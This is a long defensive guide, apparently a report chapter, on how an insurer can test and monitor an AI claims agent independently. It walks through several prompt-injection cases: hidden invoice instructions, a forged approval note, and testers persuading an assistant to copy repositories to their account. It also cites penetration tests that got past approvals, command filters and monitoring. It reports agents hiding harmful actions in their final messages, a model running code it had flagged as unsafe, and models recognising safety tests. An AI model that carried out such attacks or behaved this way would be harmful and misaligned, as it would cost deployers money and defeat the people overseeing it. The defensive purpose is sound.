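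Several insurers could save money by hiring one laboratory to test a model they all rent. But the breaches suggest that one mistake at the laboratory could mislead every insurer at once, so at least one insurer should check the laboratory's setup directly.

### What makes a second check different

A second check can catch what the first one misses only if it avoids whatever caused the first miss. The insurer could run the second check on another model family, give it different information, replace its AI with a fixed rule, or have another company operate it. Each change removes a different shared cause.

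| Second check | Shared cause it removes | Would it stop the laptop payment? | What could still defeat both checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model from another family reads the agent's transcript | Some weaknesses from one model's training | Probably not, because the transcript says "active" and has no start date | Missing or false information in the transcript |
| The same model also reads the signed policy | The incomplete lookup | Yes, if it compares the dates | Hidden text that deceives this model |
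| A fixed rule compares the damage date with the start date in the signed policy | The lookup and the model's judgement | Yes | A false damage date on the claim |
| The bank's records, compared with the platform's log | The platform's control over the record | No, because the payment was logged correctly | A wrong payment that both records show |

The check in the second row uses the same model as the claims agent, but it does better on the laptop claim than the different model in the first row because it has the policy's start date.

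A second product may change none of the four. Suppose the insurer buys a payment reviewer from a security company with a different name and its own audit report. The reviewer sends each transcript to the same model as the claims agent, through the same platform, with instructions to look for mistakes. The reviewer reads that the policy is active and approves the $380. If the platform cuts a tool result short, both products receive the shortened version, and if the platform goes down, both stop working.

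The insurer should therefore ask the vendor which model the product uses, what data it reads, which decisions follow fixed rules and whose systems it runs on. It should also ask to be told if any answer changes, because a vendor could switch to the agent's own model to save money. Even requesting a specific model may not ensure that the product uses it. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges was a different version from the one requested.

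A similar product is still worth buying if many of the first product's misses are random. In the example with 100 hard payments, a second AI reviewer of the same kind caught half of what the first had missed. It would have caught none of those if both reviewers always failed on the same 50 payments. Before paying for a year's subscription, the insurer can estimate how much the misses overlap by testing the second reviewer on known failures that the first missed.

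For the laptop claim, though, the insurer's engineers can compare the dates with a few lines of code instead of another AI product, provided someone enters the start dates from the signed policies. That code would miss every invoice with hidden instructions, but the platform's injection filter is designed to catch those.

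## How a deployer tests an agent independently

Code that compares the dates would stop another payment like the one for the laptop, but the insurer's engineers know to write it only because the mistake has already happened. To find mistakes before they cost money, the engineers have to run the whole agent on claims they choose and check the results in records that the platform doesn't write.

### From harmful outcomes to test claims

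The insurer should start by listing the outcomes it wants to avoid. Some of these can happen without an attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

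For each outcome, OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted input to the harmful effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. For the claims agent, the result might look like this:

| Harmful outcome | Inputs that could cause it | Boundary that should limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer pays a claim it doesn't owe | Claim form, invoice, lookup result | Payment function |
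| One claimant's details reach another | Another claim in the same session, hidden text in an invoice | Separate sessions, restricted lookup |
| The agent refuses an honest claim | Blurred photo, outdated policy record, false alarm from a filter | Review by a human handler |
| The agent runs up a huge bill | Lookup that keeps returning an error | Spending cap |

OpenAI also suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before another independent decision is required. Because the $500 limit applies to each payment separately, the claims agent's maximum is the total it can pay before a person looks at the account.

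According to an explainer in SC Media, testers often put hostile text only in the user's message, although agents also read retrieved documents and replies from other software. The insurer's testers therefore need to plant errors and hostile text in the form, the invoice and the lookup result.

### A copy that can fail like the original

The deployer needs to run the tests on a copy of the agent whose harmful actions have no real consequences. The copy should have the same model version, harness, instructions and tools as the live agent, but the tools should connect to invented policies and a payment ledger that holds no real money. On a rented platform, the deployer does this by creating a second deployment in a separate account with its own credentials and spending cap.

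The test tools have to be realistic, including their faults. If an engineer writes a simple stand-in for the policy lookup that returns the start date, the laptop mistake will never appear in the tests. It is safer to run the lookup's real code and replace only the data.

The engineers also have to confirm that the copy can't reach the insurer's bank or the open internet. They should monitor its network traffic from outside the copy, because the developers whose models broke into real companies had believed their test environments were isolated.

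Faulty test software can produce believable but wrong results. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one prompt-injection benchmark and found four faults:

- The software planted an attack only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. It never delivered 39 of the 43 attacks, but it counted all 43 as trials.
- It counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used that tool for its proper task.
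- The test environment lacked files that ordinary tasks needed, and the software blamed the safeguards when those tasks failed.
- It saved only percentages, so nobody could find the other three faults from the results.

The second fault inflated the attack success rate, which fell from 21.7 percent to 1.2 percent when Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with each tool. An insurer would make the same mistake if it counted every payment after a hostile invoice as a successful attack, since some of those payments might be owed.

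Shaw's audit covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common these faults are, but the insurer can guard against them with little effort. Before each run, its software can confirm that the planted text is in a document the agent will read and that the agent can complete the honest version of the task. The insurer should define success precisely, for example as a payment to a particular account, and save every step. Testers can also make one forbidden payment by hand to check that the scoring software detects it.

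### Ordinary, faulty and hostile claims

A tester can take ordinary claims from the insurer's files and change the names and account numbers. Running the agent on these claims shows how often it overpays and how often it refuses people who are owed money. The human handler's original decision may have been wrong, so when the agent and the handler disagree, someone has to read the policy.

In **faulty claims**, something goes wrong without an attacker. The lookup might return last month's status, or two members of a household might claim for the same laptop. The payment might also go through but the confirmation get lost, so the agent pays again.

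A tester can make such claims by changing a single fact in an ordinary claim so that the right decision changes too. For a policy that began on 3 March, the tester could write one claim for damage on 5 March and an otherwise identical one for damage on 1 March. If the agent pays both, it isn't taking the start date into account. This pair would have exposed the laptop mistake even if the tester knew nothing about the lookup.

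**Hostile claims** come from someone trying to deceive the agent. The insurer can adapt attacks on other kinds of agent. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the cloud company Lambda analyses 1,433 successful attacks from a competition it ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many didn't depend on the agent's job. A fake approval from a vice-president fooled an expense agent, and essentially the same trick multiplied an industrial order by fifty. The equivalent for the claims agent would be a forged note from a senior claims handler.

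Hostile cases should also combine actions that are each permitted. Help Net Security describes another Mandiant case, in which testers targeted an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a credential for an outside GitHub account they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive repositories to the testers' account.

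The boundary in that case limited which site the assistant could reach but not whose account it could use. The insurer's payment function would have the same weakness if it checked the amount and the bank but not whether the account belonged to the policyholder.

### Judging by the effect

An agent that has paid the wrong person may write a summary saying that it handled the claim normally. Testers should therefore score a run by comparing the copy's ledger with a list of the payments it should contain, and ignore the summary.

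Reading an agent's final messages is a poor way to detect an attack, as a competition on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company, shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants produced 8,648 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. In 32 of those scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid this from the user.

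Testers should record the actions an agent attempts as well as those it completes. If a malicious invoice makes the agent request a payment and the payment function refuses, the model has failed even though the boundary worked. Counting that run only as a pass would hide how often the agent depends on the payment function to block such requests.

### Breaking one safeguard on purpose

When an attack fails with every safeguard switched on, the insurer doesn't know which one stopped it or whether the others work. SC Media distinguishes testing whether an attack succeeds from testing whether each control works. It gives the example of an agent that passes its prompt-injection tests but shows classified files to people who aren't allowed to see them, because nobody tested the limits on document searches.

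The insurer can test each safeguard's backup by switching off or misconfiguring that safeguard in the copy and running the same claims again.

| Change to the copy | Test claim | What should still prevent the harm | What should raise an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection filter off | Hidden text in the invoice names a different bank account | Payment function refuses any account that isn't the policyholder's | Refused payment |
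| Lookup credential too broad | Hidden text asks for another claimant's policy | Lookup refuses policies that don't match the claim | Mismatched request |
| $500 limit removed | Valid claim for $5,000 | Limit on the bank account used for automatic payments | Payment above $500 |
| Several claims in one session | One invoice contains instructions for later claims | Payment function checks each claim separately | Two claim numbers in one session |

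If the platform doesn't let customers switch off its filter, the insurer can get much the same evidence from a short script that sends the payment function the request a deceived agent would send. If the function pays, only the platform's filter and the model's judgement protect the insurer from paying a malicious invoice.

Penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, show what such backups can miss. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

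The first product was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. Its developers gave the testers the code and a copy of the assistant in an isolated environment. Several safeguards failed:

- A developer had to approve each bug report before the assistant acted on it, but a report could contain text that was invisible on the page and visible to the assistant.
- A filter allowed only certain commands, but some of those could start other programs.
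- The assistant's container, the sealed-off space it ran in, could connect to the internet and to storage holding copies of other repositories.
- Monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

A single hostile bug report could get past all of these. The developers told the testers that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant was consenting to everything it did.

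The second product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Files also persisted between containers, so one user might have been able to read another's data. Eykholt and colleagues reported their findings to those responsible for the products. Two tests can't show how common such weaknesses are, but these products had been through stricter review than most open-source agents.

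The monitoring failure is a good reason to test alarms separately. The insurer's security team shouldn't know when a test will happen, and the testers should record how long it takes someone to react. The team should also practise stopping the agent. Cancelling a session and revoking its credential are separate steps, so a tester should try the old credential after the team stops the copy of the agent.

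### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the copy decides 300 ordinary claims without a mistake. It may still make mistakes too rarely to show up in 300 claims. If the agent fails on a share p of claims and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run one time in twenty is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

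Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong decisions this allows at 2,000 claims a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
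| 30 | 10% | 200 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

After 300 trials without a mistake, the insurer could still be making 20 wrong payments a day, worth up to $10,000. If it can tolerate only one mistake in 10,000 claims, it needs about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

One mistake in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. After fixing the cause, the engineers need a clean result on 300 new claims to bring the bound back down to 1 percent. Rerunning the same 300 isn't enough, because they have just adjusted the agent to pass those claims.

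The trials also have to be independent and resemble the insurer's real claims. Running one claim 300 times measures only how consistently the agent handles that claim. If the 300 claims are split evenly among ten types, the bound on the error rate for any single type is about 10 percent. An agent that gets one water-damage claim in fifteen wrong could still pass all 30 of its water-damage tests.

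Published security tests can have small samples. In Shaw's corrected benchmark, one of 43 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a rate of 2.3 percent with an upper bound of about 11 percent. Comparing two safeguards takes even more trials. Shaw calculates that testers need 62 attacks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60 to 35 percent. Because the benchmark used only 43, Shaw doesn't treat the lack of a clear difference between safeguards as evidence that they work equally well.

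### Why an attacker voids the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that future claims will be drawn at random from the same population as the test claims. An attacker violates this assumption by searching for a claim that works and then reusing it.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 can deceive the claims agent. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has about a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then report an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. An attacker whose software tries 10,000 wordings has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. If the attacker finds one and puts it in every invoice, the failure rate on those invoices could be close to 100 percent.

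The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe measured such searches on a large scale. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent a legitimate task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the attacker write part of one document or message that the agent would read. Software checked whether the agent took the scenario's forbidden action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also scored the agent's final message.

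| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

(The second column leaves out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

Attackers achieved their goal against Claude Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios, but an insurer that saw only the 0.5 percent figure might think the model was almost immune. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Testers who simulate attacks should therefore report how many of the harmful goals they achieved, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the system.

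These rates don't transfer directly to the claims agent. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. They also attacked models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generations, mostly with reasoning switched off, and newer models have since replaced those models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

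The result also depends on the attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's competition. Human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so neither the insurer nor criminals can use it.

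The developer Fernando Irarrázaval offered $100 to anyone who could get his email assistant to reveal a secret file. Cryptoast's *Cet agent IA a résisté à plus de 6 000 tentatives* reports that none of the more than 6,000 attacks succeeded. Under the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.05 percent. But the experiment showed only that the people attracted by a $100 prize couldn't get the file by email before Irarrázaval ended the experiment, partly because of its cost.

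Reusing a published list of attacks can be even less informative. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, and chose them because they didn't work on any of the closed models. An insurer that ran them against an agent built on one of those closed models would probably see them all fail and learn almost nothing.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

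Testing also produces a list of flaws, and comparing two lists can give an estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, tags and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If 40 percent of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of the lake's fish.

Suppose the platform provider finds 40 flaws, the insurer finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The provider found 12 of the insurer's 30, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all the flaws too, the total is:

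40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. Eight flaws in common would have given a total of 150, and 16 would have given 75. The method also assumes that both teams tested the same version of the system and that finding a flaw on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other.

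The last assumption usually fails, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Imagine that the platform really has 200 flaws, 60 of them easy and 140 hard:

| | Found by the provider | Found by the insurer | Expected on both lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 easy flaws | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| 140 hard flaws | 10 | 6 | 0.4 |
| All 200 flaws | 40 | 30 | 12.4 |

The two teams would again report 40 and 30 flaws, with about 12 in common, giving an estimated total of about 100. But 142 flaws would be unseen, not the 42 calculated from that estimate. The shared blind spot makes the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total. The insurer should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum when both teams use similar methods.

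The estimate can also be too high. If the provider tests mainly its sandbox and the insurer tests mainly its lookup, their lists will have little in common even if each team has found nearly everything in its own area. The comparison makes sense only for parts of the system that both teams tested.

Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder for agents than for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried new attacks. At worst, 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other. The researchers think this is partly because the tools had found a few tricks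 and reworded them thousands of times.

The insurer should therefore group attacks by the weakness they exploit before counting them. It will also need the provider's full list of flaws, which it may not get. Without that list, it can still have two of its own teams test the same copy of the agent without sharing their findings.

### Permission, access and cost

The insurer can attack its own payment function without asking anyone, but the platform's machines also serve other customers. A tester trying to break out of the sandbox might reach another company's data, and thousands of hostile prompts could look like real abuse. During Irarrázaval's experiment, a fraud alert got his assistant's Gmail account suspended for more than three days. If the insurer's tests ran under the same account as its live agent, a similar suspension could stop it from paying claims.

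Before testing, the insurer should read the provider's testing policy and get written permission for anything the policy doesn't clearly allow. The permission should name the accounts, dates, methods and a contact on each side. It should also require testers who reach another customer's data to stop immediately, keep no copies and tell the provider.

Even with permission, the insurer usually can't examine the model's weights or the infrastructure that customers share. The IBM team worked faster because it had the assistant's code, though it believes a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside. An insurer testing from outside will probably need more time to find the same flaws, and it won't be able to find some of them.

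A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company checked for this by measuring how often its Beam model mentioned being tested, both in safety tests and in ordinary conversations. A much higher rate in the safety tests would have suggested that they were unrealistic. The company also ran a separate set of 320 simulated tasks that gave Beam opportunities to resist shutdown or weaken oversight, and discarded runs in which an AI judge classified the model as having noticed the test.

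The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the runs in which a model mentions the test removes only the obvious cases. Reflection AI also found that several other models scored zero in a scenario about copying themselves because they never noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores therefore don't show that they resisted a temptation to copy themselves.

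The insurer has an advantage here because it can base its tests on real claims. A test claim made from last year's files, with a plausible name and a normal policy number, gives the model far fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented claim from "Test Customer 7".

Running the model may be the cheapest part of testing. Irarrázaval ran more than 6,000 attacks for just over $500, or about 8 cents each. At that price, 30,000 trials would cost about $2,500. But if a claims handler spent two minutes confirming the right answer for each claim, checking them all would take 1,000 hours. Software can score many claims against a ledger, but someone still has to establish the right answers. The insurer will probably have to settle for testing a few thousand ordinary claims and rely on payment limits to contain losses from rarer mistakes.

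### In-house testers and outside assessors

The insurer's own staff are usually better at finding ordinary mistakes. They know which policy clauses confuse people, they can use real claims without sending customers' data elsewhere, and they can rerun the tests on the day the platform announces a change. But they may share the engineers' assumptions about how the lookup works, and their manager may want the agent launched soon.

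Outside specialists usually know more about attacks, and skill matters a great deal in this work. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Five families of attack worked in several scenarios with small changes, and in each of four of those families, all the attacks came from a single person. Before hiring an assessor, the insurer should ask who will do the testing and what those people have found before.

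Hiring an outside company doesn't guarantee independence. Gray Swan (2026) distinguishes the private evaluations it does for AI developers from its public ones, which it launched in December as the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These are good terms, but Gray Swan still earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. It also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. The tracker tests models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, so it can't find a missing start date in the insurer's lookup.

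When the insurer hires an assessor to test its own agent, the contract should let the assessor choose the tests and report serious findings directly to the board. The assessor should disclose any income from the platform or the model provider. The insurer's engineers should inspect the assessor's test environment before the first run and receive the complete records afterwards so that they can reproduce any failure.

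If its budget is limited, the insurer could have its own staff test the agent with ordinary and faulty claims, and pay outsiders to attack it for two or three weeks. Both teams should test the payment function and keep their findings from each other until they finish. The insurer can then compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

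## How a deployer monitors an agent with its own records

The insurer knows the right answer to every test claim, but nobody has the right answers for the live claims the agent decides, so the insurer has to use its own records to find the agent's mistakes. The most detailed record is usually the platform's trace, a step-by-step log of each session, but the insurer needs other records to check it against.

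The trace may lack entries, as Microsoft's Copilot log did for about a year or more. It also covers only what happens on the platform. When the agent pays a claim, the trace records the request and the payment function's reply, but not whether the bank sent the money or whose account received it. A fault in the platform can also affect both the agent and the trace. If the harness attached one claimant's invoice to another person's claim, it would probably file the trace under the wrong claim too, and an investigator who read only the trace would not notice the error.

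### Records from outside the platform

| Record | What it contains | What it misses | When the deployer can have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gateway that every tool call must pass through | Calls to the deployer's tools, including refused ones | Model calls, work in the platform's sandbox, tools the platform supplies | When the deployer controls the route to its tools |
| Logs of the systems the agent changes | Completed effects, whichever route the request took | The agent's reasons, and often its failed attempts | Under any hosting arrangement |
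| Operating-system observation | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | Anything on another company's machines | When the deployer runs the machine |

The insurer can put a gateway in front of its policy lookup and payment function, since both run on its own machines. It should run the gateway itself, because one rented from the platform could share the platform's faults.

*The Three Questions Agent Security Has to Answer* (2026), a blog post from the database company MongoDB, distinguishes request logs from decision logs. A request log for the laptop claim might contain the time, the amount and the word "paid". A decision log would add whose authority the agent used and which rules the gateway applied. A reader could see that the only rule was the $500 limit and that nothing had checked the policy's start date.

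MongoDB warns that such a log fails if it covers only a sample of calls or if someone can edit it afterwards. A gateway that logged one call in twenty to save storage would have no entry for 95 percent of payments.

The insurer can't currently observe the agent's operating system because the platform runs both the harness and the sandbox. If the insurer moved the sandbox to its own servers, it could watch the commands that run there but not the harness's exchanges with the model. If it also ran the harness, it could link the commands to those exchanges.

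*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. Some of these programs read the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then looks for actions by the agent's process or its descendants that occur soon after a reply or use a filename, address or command from that reply.

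In one test, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight linked these actions, and a second model judged that they didn't fit the agent's task. The harness's own log can miss such actions because a single command can start other programs that the harness doesn't track.

AgentSight's method has trouble with delayed effects. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give the example of an agent that schedules a job and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the job in a process that didn't descend from the agent's. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs the file. In two case studies, it traced delayed actions back to the exchange with the model that had caused them. But Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread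 too far or disappear, and leave a direct comparison with AgentSight to future work.

*AgentTrace* (2026) objects that tracing at this level reveals little about an agent's intent or reasoning. For the laptop claim, the trace would have shown an ordinary lookup followed by an ordinary payment.

### Matching each payment to a claim

The insurer's most useful check is to match each payment in its ledger, every night, to a claim, an authorisation and a platform trace. The authorisation is either a human handler's approval or the record that the payment function writes when a request passes its checks. This matching needs no new technology, but the engineers have to include the claim number in every call, or the records will be hard to match.

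| Mismatch | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Payment with no claim | Someone called the payment function directly, or the agent made up a claim number |
| Payment with no authorisation | The request bypassed the checks, or the payment function failed to save its record |
| Payment with no trace | The request didn't come from the agent, or the platform's log is incomplete |
| Trace of a payment request that appears nowhere in the insurer's records | The request never arrived, and the agent may try again |
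| Two payments for one claim | The first confirmation never reached the agent, so it paid again |
| Different amounts or accounts in the trace and the ledger | A fault changed the request on the way, or the harness mixed up two claims |

Many mismatches will be harmless. For example, a request sent just before midnight may appear in one day's trace and the next day's ledger. The insurer can recheck most mismatches a day later before anyone investigates. But it should immediately investigate a payment with no claim, because a stranger may be about to collect another $500.

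If the insurer starts from the ledger, it finds payments that shouldn't exist, but not claims that the agent lost. It should therefore also start from the day's 2,000 claims and confirm that each ended in a payment, a refusal or a referral to a handler.

The laptop payment would pass all these checks, because its records agree with each other even though the decision was wrong. To find this mistake, someone has to compare the claim with the signed policy.

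### How long a wrong payment goes unnoticed

The insurer's handlers can't reread every claim. Suppose the agent decides 0.1 percent of its 2,000 daily claims wrongly, handlers review a random 5 percent, and they recognise 80 percent of the errors they see:

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.08 detections a day

That is one detection every 12.5 days on average (1 / 0.08), by which time the agent has made about 25 wrong decisions. If errors occur independently, there is about a 9 percent chance that the insurer will detect none in 30 days.

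Random review works much better for large faults. If a harness update raised the error rate to 5 percent, the same handlers would detect about four errors a day.

For rare errors, the insurer can choose its reviews more carefully. Suppose 10 percent of claims are risky because the damage happened close to the policy's start date, the bank account is new or the lookup returned an error, and that these 200 claims contain 60 percent of the agent's errors. Here is what different choices would achieve:

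| Daily reviews | Detections a day | Average time between detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random claims | 0.08 | 12.5 days |
| 200 random claims | 0.16 | 6.3 days |
| 100 risky claims | 0.48 | 2.1 days |
| 80 risky claims and 20 others | 0.39 | 2.6 days |

Spending all 100 reviews on risky claims finds errors about six times as fast for the same work, but nobody would look at the other 1,800 claims, which contain 40 percent of the errors. If the handlers reviewed 20 of those claims a day, they would find an error only about once every 141 days, but they would have some chance of noticing a kind of mistake that the insurer hadn't thought of. An occasional larger random sample would help more.

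The 80 percent figure depends on what the handlers can read. Handlers who see only the trace will miss nearly every error like the laptop payment, because the trace shows "active". If they recognised only 10 percent of errors, the 12.5 days would become 100. Giving them the signed policy could therefore help more than doubling the number of reviews would.

Customers also help the insurer find some mistakes, because they will often complain about a wrongly refused claim, but they are much less likely to complain about a payment they weren't owed.

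### Whose name is in the log

Once someone has found a wrong payment, an investigator needs to know who or what made it. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* reports on a survey, published in November 2026, in which 40 percent of organisations, and 46 percent of those in the financial sector, had been unable to reconstruct an AI agent's actions. The survey came from a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, and concerned software development, where agents do very different work from a claims agent.

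One likely reason is that many agents don't act under their own names. In the same survey, 53 percent of engineers logged agents' actions under the engineers' own identities or personal access tokens. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports similar practices in a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. It found that 43 percent of organisations gave agents a shared or generic service account and 31 percent let them operate under a human user's identity, with some doing both.

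An agent's actions can appear under a person's name even when everyone uses the system as intended. Suppose a claims handler asks an agent to find a policy file. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that the agent exchanges the handler's sign-in for an access token, a temporary pass to the system that holds the file. Microsoft's identity service issues this token to the handler, so access rules aimed at the agent don't cover such requests. A rule about network location checks where the handler signed in rather than where the agent is running. If the agent opened 300 files overnight, the file system's log could list them under the handler's name, which would look like theft.

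An agent that works without a signed-in user gets a token in its own name. Microsoft also lets an agent have its own user account, as an employee would. Microsoft records these two kinds of sign-in in different logs, so an investigator who searches only one log may miss the sign-ins in the other. If an agent uses an API key (a fixed password for software) instead, it bypasses Microsoft's access rules.

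MongoDB describes the opposite problem. A user signs in to an agent, the agent calls its tools under a shared service account, and the database records only "the agent", so nobody can tell which user asked for the data. MongoDB recommends issuing a new token for each system the agent calls, valid only for that system and still linked to the original user. Each system can then check that the user, the agent and the tool all have permission. This fails if a system accepts any properly signed token without checking that the token was meant for it.

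The insurer's gateway should record the agent, the person it acts for, and the claim number. No employee starts the work on ordinary claims, so the agent should have an identity that no other software uses. As a quick test, MongoDB suggests asking what one agent did for one user in a given period, and on whose authority, then counting the systems someone has to search for the answer.

### The agent that spent $50,000 in an hour

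Good records help an investigator after a failure, but some failures do their damage before anyone can review the records. Mandiant's runaway accounting agent made about 15,000 calls in under an hour. At roughly $3.33 each, they cost about $50,000. Help Net Security reports that the agent also disrupted active business transactions.

The claims agent might need four tool calls per claim, or about 330 an hour. A limit of 1,000 calls an hour would leave plenty of room for busy periods. The accounting agent made more than 250 calls a minute, so it would have reached this limit within four minutes, at a cost of about $3,300.

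A limit on the number of calls per claim would work sooner. If an honest claim needs four calls, the gateway can stop the session after 20 and send the claim to a handler. The gateway can also count identical requests. A simple counter would have stopped the research agent that Zheng and colleagues describe, which kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments.

The gateway can't count model calls that the platform's harness makes, so the insurer also needs a spending cap on the platform. The insurer should give the agent its own quota for the policy lookup, so that human handlers can still use the lookup if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

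Limits on calls don't prevent wrong payments, so payments need a separate daily total. The payment function, rather than the agent, should decide which claims go to a human, because a deceived agent might never ask for review. According to Mondaq, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report warns that the system deciding whether to ask for human review is often the one an attacker can manipulate.

It's hard to say how often agents run out of control like this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a catalogue of incidents by the security company Cyera, includes runaway bills and endless loops, but it gives the number of financial losses as 10 in a chart and 19 in the text.

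### Practising the shutdown

Limits give people time to stop the agent, but stopping it may take days. Organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets. In that time, a compromised claims agent with no limit on its daily total could pay out as much as $2.5 million.

Help Net Security points out that revoking a credential can break other services that use it, and there may be no record of which services those are. An agent may also hold credentials for several companies' systems. TecnoAndroid reports that in one month, 60 percent of Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents in monitored organisations contacted at least two outside vendors. As with the support ticket, none of those vendors sees everything the agent does. TecnoAndroid recommends listing the credentials each agent holds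 with each vendor and rehearsing how to revoke them all.

Switching the agent off in one place can leave it running elsewhere. Microsoft's "Disable" button for risky agents blocks sign-ins to Microsoft's identity service and connected apps, so it wouldn't revoke a key from an unconnected email provider. Microsoft rechecks its access rules only when an agent requests a new token, typically because the old one has expired or a critical event has occurred. An agent that already has a token may therefore keep working for a while after an administrator adds a rule to block it.

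The insurer could run a drill like this, first on the test copy and then on the live agent at a quiet hour:

1. Tell the person on duty that someone has compromised the agent, and start a clock.
2. Make the payment function refuse the agent's requests, since that is where money leaves.
3. Cancel the running sessions and send new claims to human handlers.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials at the policy system and at every other vendor on the list.
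5. Try each old credential, and look for scheduled jobs or queued payments that could still run.
6. Record when the last credential stopped working and which human tasks the shutdown interrupted.

The person on duty must be able to do all this without waiting for a committee. Mondaq argues that naming someone in an inventory achieves little unless that person has the practical authority to suspend the agent. It also advises companies to report revocation times to the board.

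### Privacy, cost and false alarms

Monitoring creates another copy of sensitive data. A tool that reads decrypted messages, such as AgentSight, would collect claimants' bank details and anything employees typed to the agent. A gateway's log can contain much of the same information. For nightly matching, the insurer needs only claim numbers, times, amounts and a coded version of each account number. It may need the full documents if a policyholder disputes a decision two years later, but it can keep those in a separate store that fewer people can open.

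The monitoring software may slow the agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9 percent on three coding tasks, and AgentLoupe's slowdown on similar tasks was at most 8 percent. Human review is a larger burden. If each review takes five minutes, 100 reviews a day take more than eight hours, a full working day for one handler.

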